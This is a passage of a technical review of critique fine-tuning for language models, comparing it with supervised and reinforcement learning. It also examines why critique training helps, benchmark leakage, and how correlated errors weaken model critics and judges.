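| Average | 48.9 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| MATH-500 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 79.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 33.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.9 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

The averages are nearly equal, and Wang, Yue and Chen advertise on their project page similar performance with 144 times less computation. That ratio counts only the computation used to train the solver. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating solutions for the model to learn from, and the 1,152 hours include it. In CFT, the equivalent work is writing the critiques, which GPT-4o did beforehand on OpenAI's computers, so the ratio leaves it out.

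Suppose the critiques average 300 tokens, GPT-4o costs $10 per million tokens written, and a GPU-hour costs $2. The critiques would then cost $150 and the training $16, against $2,304 for SimpleRL. SimpleRL would cost about 14 times as much as CFT, compared with 144 times when only training is counted. This is a rough estimate because the prices are assumptions and it leaves out what GPT-4o charges for reading the questions and answers.

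The comparison omits the teacher model's fee and, more importantly, CFT's dependence on a teacher. SimpleRL-Zero needs problems with known final answers but no stronger model. CFT needs a model that can already judge the solutions, so it suits developers who want to bring a small model closer to an existing large one. It offers much less to a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

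### Six hundred critiques of one problem

In June 2025, a group including two of the same researchers trained models on critiques of many solutions to a single problem (Wang, Nie and colleagues, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*). Earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning on one problem could greatly improve a model's maths, and the group wanted to know whether critiques could do the same with less compute.

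Their main problem concerns the wind pressure on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed. Given the pressure at 8 miles per hour on one sail, the solver has to find the speed that produces a certain pressure on another. The team built the dataset in four steps:

1. Ten open models, including versions of Qwen3, Phi-4 and MiMo, each wrote ten solutions.
2. Seven commercial models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each critiqued all 100 solutions, for 700 critiques.
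3. The team removed 43 critiques as incorrect or inconsistent.
4. They dropped the longest and shortest of the rest to leave 600.

They repeated this with three other problems. The objective was the same as in ordinary CFT. As a control, they had the same seven teachers write 700 solutions to the sail problem and trained models on 600 correct ones. They also trained models on solutions to all 40,900 problems in the collection the sail problem came from. The table shows averages over six benchmarks, with AIME 2025 in place of GSM8K. The reinforcement learning scores come from the earlier work.

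| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 27.1 |
| SFT, one problem | 18.5 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| SFT, 40,900 problems | 22.2 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 25.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, one problem | **33.8** | 19.0 | 40.2 | – |
| CFT, one problem | 32.8 | **21.7** | **42.2** | **36.0** |

Training on 600 correct solutions to the sail problem made all four models worse, while training on 600 critiques made all four better. The improvement therefore doesn't come from just any text by strong teachers about this problem. Correct solutions to one problem tend to repeat each other, whereas the critiques respond to 100 different attempts.

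Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 5 GPU-hours, compared with over 120 for reinforcement learning to reach a similar score on MATH-500. Generating the critiques is less of a concern here than with 50,000 critiques, because all 700 total under half a million tokens at the reported average of 614 each, though some of the teachers also reason at length before answering.

Although the model trained on critiques of only one problem, the team used 500 other maths problems with known answers to choose a checkpoint. They saved one every ten steps and kept the one that did best on those problems. The choice matters because the model goes through the 600 critiques dozens of times in 50 steps, and the project page acknowledges some overfitting by that point. In the published example, the model correctly solves a modular arithmetic problem at step 50 but ends its answer with "Conclusion: right",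 the phrase that closes a critique. A developer without the 500 extra problems would have to guess when to stop training.

The untrained scores are also rather low. Wang, Nie and colleagues include a separate re-evaluation of these models under a standard procedure, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 32.2 before any training. Measured from that score, CFT's gain is 10.0 points instead of 14.9. On AIME 2024, the untrained model scored 20.7% in the re-evaluation, higher than the 18.8% after CFT. The same correction applies to the January experiments, where this base model had scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024. The correction doesn't affect the comparisons between CFT and SFT.

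### Which problem, and whose solutions

The choice of problem made a noticeable difference. To measure difficulty, the team had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 100 solutions to each problem and another model grade them, with half marks for partly correct ones.

| Problem | Marks out of 100 | Average after CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure on a sail | 49 | 42.2 |
| Common divisors of 9,240 and 13,860 | 93 | 37.9 |
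| A circle through three points | 83 | 38.7 |
| The 2,023rd derivative of *xe*<sup>*x*</sup> | 10 | 36.3 |
| All four together | 58.8 | 40.1 |

Wang, Nie and colleagues conclude that moderately difficult problems work best, because they produce a mix of right and wrong solutions to critique. This is plausible, but only one of the four problems tested was moderately difficult. The main results use the best of the four, and the other three gave averages below the 40.2 from reinforcement learning. All four beat SFT on 40,900 problems by a wide margin, so the advantage over SFT is much better supported than the advantage over reinforcement learning.

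Variety among the solutions helped too. The average score was 42.2 when ten models wrote the 100 solutions, but 37.6 or 38.7, depending on the model, when one model wrote them all. In the SCRIT experiments, using one solver instead of seven lowered a critic's score by less than a point, probably because those critics trained on thousands of different problems, which already supplied enough variety.

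Careful filtering seems to have mattered less. The one training record that the paper prints in full contains an incorrect critique. The solution gives the cube root of 2,048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The critique accepts this, then checks the answer by calculating 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32, the pressure stated in the problem. The result is actually 27, so correct division would have exposed the error. The critique was written to fit its verdict, but the model trained on data that included it still improved.

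The method also worked on three sets of logic questions from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard benchmark. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques for a single question about cause and effect raised its accuracy on other such questions from 24.0% to 41.5%, while SFT raised it to 27.5%. The training question didn't need to come from the same set as the test questions. On questions about ambiguous pronouns, the model scored 24.2% after training on critiques for one of them and 28.3% after training on critiques for a question about calculating times. What the model learned was evidently not specific to the task, and rival explanations for CFT's gains build on results like this one.

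Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results with models that already reason well, and say the method works best on base models with little further training. Their three Qwen base models gained between 8.9 and 14.9 points, while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct gained 4.2. Llama was the only one of the four main models with instruction training and the only one from outside the Qwen family, so either difference could explain its smaller gain.

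## Where the gains from critique training come from

In the original experiments, all three base models did better after critique fine-tuning than after supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher's answers. Wang, Yue and Chen attribute the difference to critique itself, arguing that a model that practises finding mistakes learns to reason better. At least four other explanations fit some of the evidence, and several could be true at once.

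| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Critique teaches a model to check its work | Accurate, specific critiques help more than generic or mismatched ones |
| Critiques contain the teacher's solutions | Training on those solutions works as well |
| The SFT baselines were weak | CFT's lead shrinks when somebody improves the baseline |
| The base model already had the ability | Very different kinds of training give similar gains, but only on some models |
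| Leaked test problems or favourable checkpoints inflated the scores | The gains shrink on new problems |

### Solutions inside the critiques

A small model could learn from the corrected working in a critique and gain nothing from the fault-finding around it.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found something similar for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a related method in which a strong model's judgments guide the training. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a weaker teacher, such as GPT-3.5, and then collect feedback from GPT-4 or Claude, which seems to help a lot. When the stronger model was also the teacher in the first stage, the feedback added little or nothing, so most of its apparent benefit had come from access to a better model.

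The GPT-4o baseline in the CFT study is fairly good evidence against this objection. It had the same teacher as CFT and did worse, so a better teacher can't explain all of CFT's gains. But critiques may still present the teacher's solutions in a more useful form. A CFT record often contains two attempts at the problem, the supplied answer and the critique's correction, while a baseline record contains one.

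In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues improved code-writing models without using a teacher's critiques. They trained the models by reinforcement learning and replaced 20% of the usual training data with critique tasks. In each task, the model reads a question and a solution, writes a critique, and earns a reward only if its final verdict is right. These models beat those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on every benchmark the team tried, including logic questions that involve no code. Learning to judge programs seems to help a model write them, even without seeing corrections, but it's possible that any second kind of task would have helped.

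Critiques can also help when the critic is worse at solving problems than the model it critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a model that scored 40.0% on AIME problems wrote critiques that improved the answers of a model that scored 71.7%. The weaker model can't have supplied many solutions that the stronger one lacked. However, the stronger model read the critiques while answering, so the result shows only that critiques can contain useful information besides a solution.

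### How strong the baselines were

On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT on GPT-4o's answers left the average score slightly below the untrained model's. Accuracy fell more on MATH, from 49.8% to 45.5%, and on GSM8K, from 85.4% to 77.4%, but five more correct answers on AMC 2023 offset much of this loss in the average.

Training on good solutions shouldn't make a model worse at school maths, so something else in the training setup probably caused the drop. One possible cause is the answer format. Wang, Yue and Chen told GPT-4o to finish its answers with the word "Answer:", but their test prompt asked for the final answer in a box. SFT changes how a model responds to a question on its own, which is what the test measures. CFT trains the model to respond to a question accompanied by an answer, so it may change the model's usual way of answering less. If so, part of CFT's lead comes from avoiding the drop that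 SFT caused.

An outside group found the opposite ranking. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained two small models on 100,000 WebInstruct questions, each with a larger relative as its teacher. All the methods used the same number of training steps. These are averages over five maths benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because one of the printed averages doesn't match its row:

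| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| SFT on the dataset's answers | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| CFT | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Critique-Guided Distillation | **46.9** | **46.1** |

With the same teacher, ordinary SFT beat CFT by 2.2 and 2.8 points. But the last row is the team's own method, and they had little reason to find the best settings for CFT, which was sensitive to them. Raising the learning rate from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> lowered CFT's average score by 9.2 points, compared with 2.6 for their method. Both of their students had also been fine-tuned before, whereas the original study used base models.

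Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also tested the CFT model that Wang, Yue and Chen released. It averaged 48.9% on five benchmarks, close to the 50.2% reported in the original paper. This result supports CFT's reported scores, and the doubt is about how much CFT improves on SFT.

The same paper reports that training on the original GPT-4o critiques lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 76.9% to 55.6%. After SFT on the teacher's answers, the score was 77.5%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the fall to format drift, in which a model trained only on critiques becomes less likely to answer in the requested form. Wang, Yue and Chen had seen an improvement on the same test, from 26.6% to 33.5%, but they started with a base model that had little instruction-following ability to lose. CFT therefore looks much riskier for a finished assistant than for a base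 model.

### Keeping the answer and changing the critique

Critique-Guided Distillation avoids format drift by moving the critique from the target to the input. The student answers a question, and the teacher critiques that answer and writes a revision, *r*. The student then trains to produce the revision:

*L*<sub>CGD</sub> = −log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*r* | *x*, *ŷ*, *c*)

For the pencil problem, the target would be "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33", and the critique would be part of the input. At test time, the model gets only the question.

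This design also allows a cleaner experiment because the developers can change the critique while keeping the target the same. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did this with about 10,000 problems and ran each version three times.

| Critique shown during training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
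| About an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The models in all three rows learned from the same corrected answers, so the teacher's solutions can't explain the differences. Relevant critiques worked best, as the error-checking explanation predicts. But the first two rows differ by only about seven of the 500 questions on MATH-500, and by only one or two questions on each of the two smaller tests. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about CFT, because CFT trains the model to write the critiques.

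### Abilities the model already had

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even when it is trained with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that a fair coin flip decides whether each answer earns a reward, so right and wrong answers have the same chance. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, whatever they contain.

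According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training with faulty rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with faulty rewards.

CFT's gains depend on the model in a similar way. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' results include two models trained on the same 50,000 GPT-4o critiques. On the four benchmarks that both took (MATH-500, Minerva-Math, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023), their averages work out as follows:

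| Model | Before CFT | After CFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 56.9% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.3% | 32.8% | 2.5 |

The two models started within two points of each other, but critique training raised Llama's score by only 2.5 points and the other model's by ten times as much. Llama's earlier instruction training may account for some of this difference. Still, if the models had learned mathematics or error-checking from scratch from the critiques, Llama should have gained more.

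Wang, Nie and colleagues accept this explanation, describing their one-problem CFT method as releasing reasoning potential "inherited from the pre-training stage". It's hard to see how else 600 critiques of one problem could improve a model's performance on thousands of unrelated problems. But training on 600 correct solutions to the same problem made the models worse, so even if the ability was already there, critiques seem to be better than solutions at releasing it.

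Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. One theory attributes the gains to clipping, which limits how much a training step can change the probability of a word. *Checking the Checkers* reports an argument that clipping amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that the updates mainly change how varied the model's choices are. Another study found the effect of clipping too small to matter and attributed the gains to the model's strength.

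The prompt format also affects the measured gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that base Qwen models did much worse when tested with the official chat format, which they had not been trained on. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it already got without that format. The low starting scores in the CFT papers may be partly due to the same effect.

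### Leaked problems and favourable checkpoints

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training text included the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
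| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. To test it on problems it couldn't have memorised, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions with random numbers. Only correct rewards produced a steady improvement on these, which suggests that random rewards had mostly helped the model recall answers.

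Several of the benchmarks in the CFT papers are therefore unreliable for Qwen models, but leakage doesn't explain CFT's lead over SFT very well. Both methods started from the same model, so leakage would explain the lead only if training on critiques brought out memorised answers better than training on solutions. CFT's largest lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on Minerva-Math, which shows almost no sign of leakage, although the exact size of that lead is doubtful.

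Wang, Yue and Chen chose checkpoints by their MATH-500 scores, which slightly inflated the MATH results. This probably matters less, because they did the same for SFT, so it favours CFT only if CFT's scores varied more between checkpoints.

### Critiques without an outside teacher

Self-critique fine-tuning trains a model on its own critiques, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models solve maths problems, critique their own solutions and give a final answer. They kept the critiques that ended in the right answer, whether or not the original solution was right, and trained the same models to reproduce them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same amount of their own correct solutions. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500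 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | No further training | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions on all four models, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. This is good evidence that critiques can help without a better teacher, though the largest gap is probably overstated. Wang, Song and colleagues tried seven ratios of wrong to right solutions on the 7-billion-parameter model and chose the best one using the test benchmarks. The other six ratios averaged 60.5, which would reduce the lead from 2.6 to 1.4 points.

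They also tried DeepSeek-R1 as an outside teacher. Training on its solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55.6% to 59.2%, and training on its critiques raised it to 60.2%. Training on the original WebInstruct critiques lowered the score to 44.8%. Those critiques are short, while this model had learned to reason at length, so the harm from a critique's style can evidently outweigh the benefit of its content.

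Self-critique training improved the model as a critic. When it corrected another model's AIME solutions, the share of correct final answers rose from 20.0% to 33.3%. But the model gets 60.2% when it solves the problems directly, so it would have done far better by ignoring the solutions it was correcting. A model's skill at critique therefore doesn't closely track its skill at solving problems.

### Training only on retrospection

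Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested whether a coding agent can improve by learning only to explain its past attempts. They call the method retrospection-only fine-tuning, or ROFT. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent makes 64 attempts at software tasks, reading and editing files and running commands for up to 100 turns.
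2. The same model writes four short accounts of each attempt, using a summary of its actions, the final code and the test results.
3. The model trains to reproduce the accounts, with the attempt as input.
4. The updated model attempts more tasks.

The agent is prompted to describe a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if it was wrong, and the situations in which the lesson applies. In one case, a database tool crashed because one of its parameters had the same name as a user's field, "session". The agent renamed the parameter in one function but overlooked another function with the same conflict. In its account, the agent identified the incomplete fix and recommended checking related functions in future.

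The model trains on accounts of both failures and successes, and nobody checks whether the accounts are right. Old accounts aren't in its context when it attempts new tasks, so any benefit has to come from the training.

The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems. An appendix compares ROFT with five other methods, all adapted to this setting:

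| Method | What the model learns from | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.2% |
| Experiential reinforcement learning | Reflections on failures and successful second attempts | 45.6% |
| CFT | Critiques by GPT-6 Luna | 46.0% |
| Self-critique fine-tuning | Its own critiques and successful revisions | 46.8% |
| Simple self-distillation | Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0% |
| GRPO | Rewards based mainly on passing tests | 48.0% |
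| ROFT | Its own accounts of its attempts | **49.2%** |

ROFT solved 246 tasks and GRPO solved 240, which is effectively a tie. But ROFT was much faster, reaching 49.0% after 1.29 hours of training, whereas GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, ROFT solved 58.8% and GRPO 55.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the paper reports 26.8% for ROFT in the abstract but 29.0% in the results. The appendix lists 212 solved tasks out of 731, which supports 29.0%. GRPO solved 25.3% and the untrained model 23.9%.

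The comparison with CFT counts against the theory that a teacher's knowledge drives the gains. GPT-6 Luna had the test results for each attempt, but its critiques raised the score by only 1.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the small model's own accounts. Light and colleagues suspect that a model learns less from text unlike its own. The score was 47.4% when a frozen copy of the original model wrote the accounts, which fits that idea, although the difference is only nine tasks.

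Self-distillation, which trains the model to repeat its own attempts without explanations, a teacher or a check for correctness, provided 2.8 of the 5 points. It used attempts collected before training, while ROFT kept collecting new ones. When Light and colleagues trained ROFT on explanations collected beforehand, it solved 48.0% of the 500 tasks, only five more tasks than self-distillation. Much of ROFT's gain may therefore come from further training on the model's own text about similar tasks, whether or not that text explains the attempts.

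Other experiments suggest that the content of the accounts does matter. In one, Light and colleagues asked for accounts of how the agent could have finished successful tasks faster. Its later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns, with no reward for brevity. The agent solved slightly fewer tasks, 58.4% instead of 61.6%.

In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra judged whether each turn in a set of old attempts was correct. After ten ROFT updates, 32% of the correct turns had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. For GRPO, the shares were 44% and 45%. ROFT's training on explanations seems to have favoured correct decisions, even though the model never trained on the decisions themselves.

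The model solved 246 tasks both with and without being told whether an attempt had passed. The agent runs its own tests as it works, and the results probably gave it enough information.

Light and colleagues also trained the model repeatedly on single tasks that it had failed in its first 64 attempts. GRPO can't learn from these tasks because every attempt earns the same reward. With ROFT, the success rate reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. They present this as learning that begins without a single success, but the model may have been able to solve these tasks occasionally from the start. A model with a 3.29% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about 12% of the time, and one with a 1.75% chance would do so about 32% of the time. A task that began with two successes in 64 attempts gives clearer evidence of learning, since its success rate rose to about 12% after 40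 updates and 16% after 100.

The average reward on the main training tasks peaked at 0.563 near update 18, then fell to 0.483 by update 40. The team suspects the accounts became repetitive as the model returned to familiar tasks.

### Error detection inside the model

If models can already detect errors internally, critique training might work by making them use that ability more. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this ability by inserting arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' reasoning. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%.

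The pattern also appeared on unpublished problems, so the models probably weren't just remembering the answers. It persisted when the team hid the question from the model as it wrote its final answer, so the models probably weren't ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again either.

Phan and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations while they wrote right answers after faulty reasoning and after sound reasoning. They call the average difference a critique vector:

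*v* = average of (*h*<sub>faulty</sub> − *h*<sub>sound</sub>)

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer. Adding a multiple of *v* to that state made the models better at detecting errors, and subtracting it made them worse. The models therefore had some ability to detect errors without any critique fine-tuning, and a simple intervention could strengthen it.

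The models rarely used this capacity on their own mistakes. When their reasoning on GSM8K went wrong without an inserted error, they still reached the right answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. Researchers found the same gap between inserted and natural errors when they tried to teach small models self-correction. Measuring the critique vector before and after CFT would directly test whether the training strengthens error-checking.

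### Controls that would isolate critique

*CritICL* (2026) demonstrates a useful way to separate these explanations, although it puts critiques in the prompt instead of training on them. It compares critiques matched to a model's typical failures with generic critiques, mismatched critiques, wrong answers without critiques, and correct examples. The matched critiques worked best.

A training experiment could do the same by giving copies of one model the same questions and wrong answers but different targets. For the pencil problem, they might be:

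| Training target | What it would mean if this worked as well as the full critique |
|---|---|
| "Step 1 is wrong: 4 × 12 is 48, not 46. The correct answer is 33." | This is the full critique |
| "Step 1 is wrong because the multiplication is incorrect." | The model doesn't need the corrected working |
| "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33." | The corrected working accounts for the gain |
| "Step 2 is wrong: 48 − 15 is 33, not 35." | The critique doesn't have to fit the answer |
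| "Wrong." | The verdict is enough |
| The model's own answer, right or wrong | Further training is enough to bring out the ability |

One teacher should write all the critiques and corrections, and the targets should be similar in length where possible. Each version needs its own learning rate search, because a rate that suits one kind of target may ruin training on another. The experiment should include at least one model from outside the Qwen family and, for each model, a version trained only on the answer format.

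The developers should test on problems written after the models' release and use a separate set to choose checkpoints. They would also need far more questions than most of these studies used. If two methods each score around 50% on separate sets of questions, a 2-point difference is statistically significant only with about 4,800 questions per method. Testing both methods on the same questions lowers that number, but AIME's 30 would still be far too few.

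## What goes wrong when critics learn from model judgments

Most critics learn from critiques, scores or filters from other models. If those models share the faults of the critic, or of the solver it critiques, training can't remove those faults and may strengthen them. This circularity can cause three kinds of harm, and each needs its own test.

| Harm | What it looks like in the pencil data | Test |
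|---|---|---|
| The critic copies its teacher's mistakes | The teacher approves 4 × 12 = 46, and so does the critic | Score both against known answers |
| The critic shares the solver's blind spots | The solver writes 46, and the critic also gets 46 when it checks | Compare the critic's miss rate on this solver's errors and on an unrelated solver's |
| The critic's judgments lose variety | The critic comments on the arithmetic of every answer and never notices a misread question | Count the distinct valid faults in several critiques of one answer |

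### Copied mistakes

A teacher model's random mistakes do less harm than its systematic ones, as with human raters. This may be one reason critique fine-tuning worked even though about 20% of the critiques checked contained errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a statistical paper on training a student model to match a teacher, reports that a student can do better with an accurate teacher's outputs than with the original data, because the outputs are less noisy. But if the teacher is biased, the student can keep that bias however much data it gets.

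Lan and colleagues argue that flawed GPT-4 critiques in their training data limited earlier critics. On each of two benchmarks, a model trained on Lan and colleagues' pooled critiques scored about 22% higher on average than models trained on older and much larger datasets. The datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so mistakes copied from GPT-4 may explain only part of the gap.

A critic's rate of agreement with its teacher is a poor measure even of how well it has copied the teacher. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce a teacher model's verdicts on exam questions. The teacher had passed 93.3% of the questions, so the model matched its verdicts about 93% of the time by passing almost everything. But the model caught only 8.3% of the questions that the teacher had failed, or about 20 out of 240.

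The remedy is to grade the student model against the facts. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained small models to summarise and label articles, and its judges compared each output with the full article rather than with the teacher's answer.

Students don't copy everything from their teachers, though. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The students were on average 3.3 points more accurate than their teachers, and they improved most when student and teacher started with different strengths.

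### Shared blind spots

Suppose a solver gets 30% of questions wrong and a critic misses 20% of the errors. If the critic's misses have nothing to do with the solver's weaknesses, 6% of all answers are wrong and pass unseen. If shared faults raise the miss rate to 60%, the figure is 18%. This is what happens with 1,000 answers, assuming the critic accepts every right one:

| | Independent critic | Critic with shared faults |
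|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the critic accepts | 60 | 180 |
| All answers the critic accepts | 760 | 880 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| Solver's error rate, judging by the critic's rejections | 24% | 12% |

The last row is the most misleading for a developer because the critic with shared faults makes the solver look twice as good as the independent critic does.

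The critic with shared faults doesn't have to be worse overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models fail together:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Let *p*₁ be the solver's error rate, *p*₂ the share of questions on which the critic would accept a wrong answer, and *ρ* the correlation between the two kinds of failure. With *p*₁ = 0.3 and *p*₂ = 0.2, the solver is wrong and the critic accepts its answer on 6% of questions if *ρ* = 0, and on 18% if *ρ* is about 0.65. The critic would accept a wrong answer on a fifth of the questions in both cases, but in the second case the solver gets most of those questions wrong.

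Comparing the critic with its teacher can't reveal a blind spot they share. Suppose both accept the same 880 of 1,000 answers and reject the same 120. Their verdicts would be the same whether those 120 were the solver's only errors or both models had missed others. The developer therefore needs some other way of knowing which answers are right.

Contradictions are a partial exception. If two models both accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater, they must share a mistake, and this is clear without knowing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to 15 open models on several datasets. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. But the check finds nothing if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.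 A critic whose training makes it more consistent may therefore pass this check while still sharing many errors with other models.

### How alike models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

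Some of this may happen because one wrong option looks more plausible than the others. Even then, a critic that picks the same wrong option as the solver will still accept it. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, weaker models got inflated scores, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the answers.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked more of a small Qwen model's answers correct than Llama 3.1 70B's (71% versus 67%), even though the small model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they may not predict how similar two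 models' written critiques would be.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation would raise it above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The right answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

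Voting also failed on legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Pooling critiques from several teachers is likely to cause similar losses wherever the teachers make the same mistakes.

The usual advice is to choose a critic from another model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models helped least when they checked their own solutions and most when they checked solutions from other families. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more wrong ones the checker accepted.

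Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit from pairing models from different families. In one comparison, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They read the verdicts from the models' internal states and used fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues had models judge each other's solutions, which is closer to what a critic does. A critic from another family is probably worth using unless it is much less accurate.

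A teacher can also pick up an error from the solution it is given. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher continue 85 wrong student solutions from various points, on problems the teacher could usually solve alone. As the part it was given grew longer, its success rate fell from 82% to 29%, and the share of continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the teacher had to list the errors instead, the share of its reported errors that were real stayed about the same. This is a good argument for asking teachers for critiques, although the test didn't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

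### Judges that favour their own students

A related problem affects the final evaluation. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

Their leakage score measures how much more a judge likes its own student than the other teacher does. A score of 20% could mean, for instance, that each judge prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other's student in 40%. These are the scores for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students:

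| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data's writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

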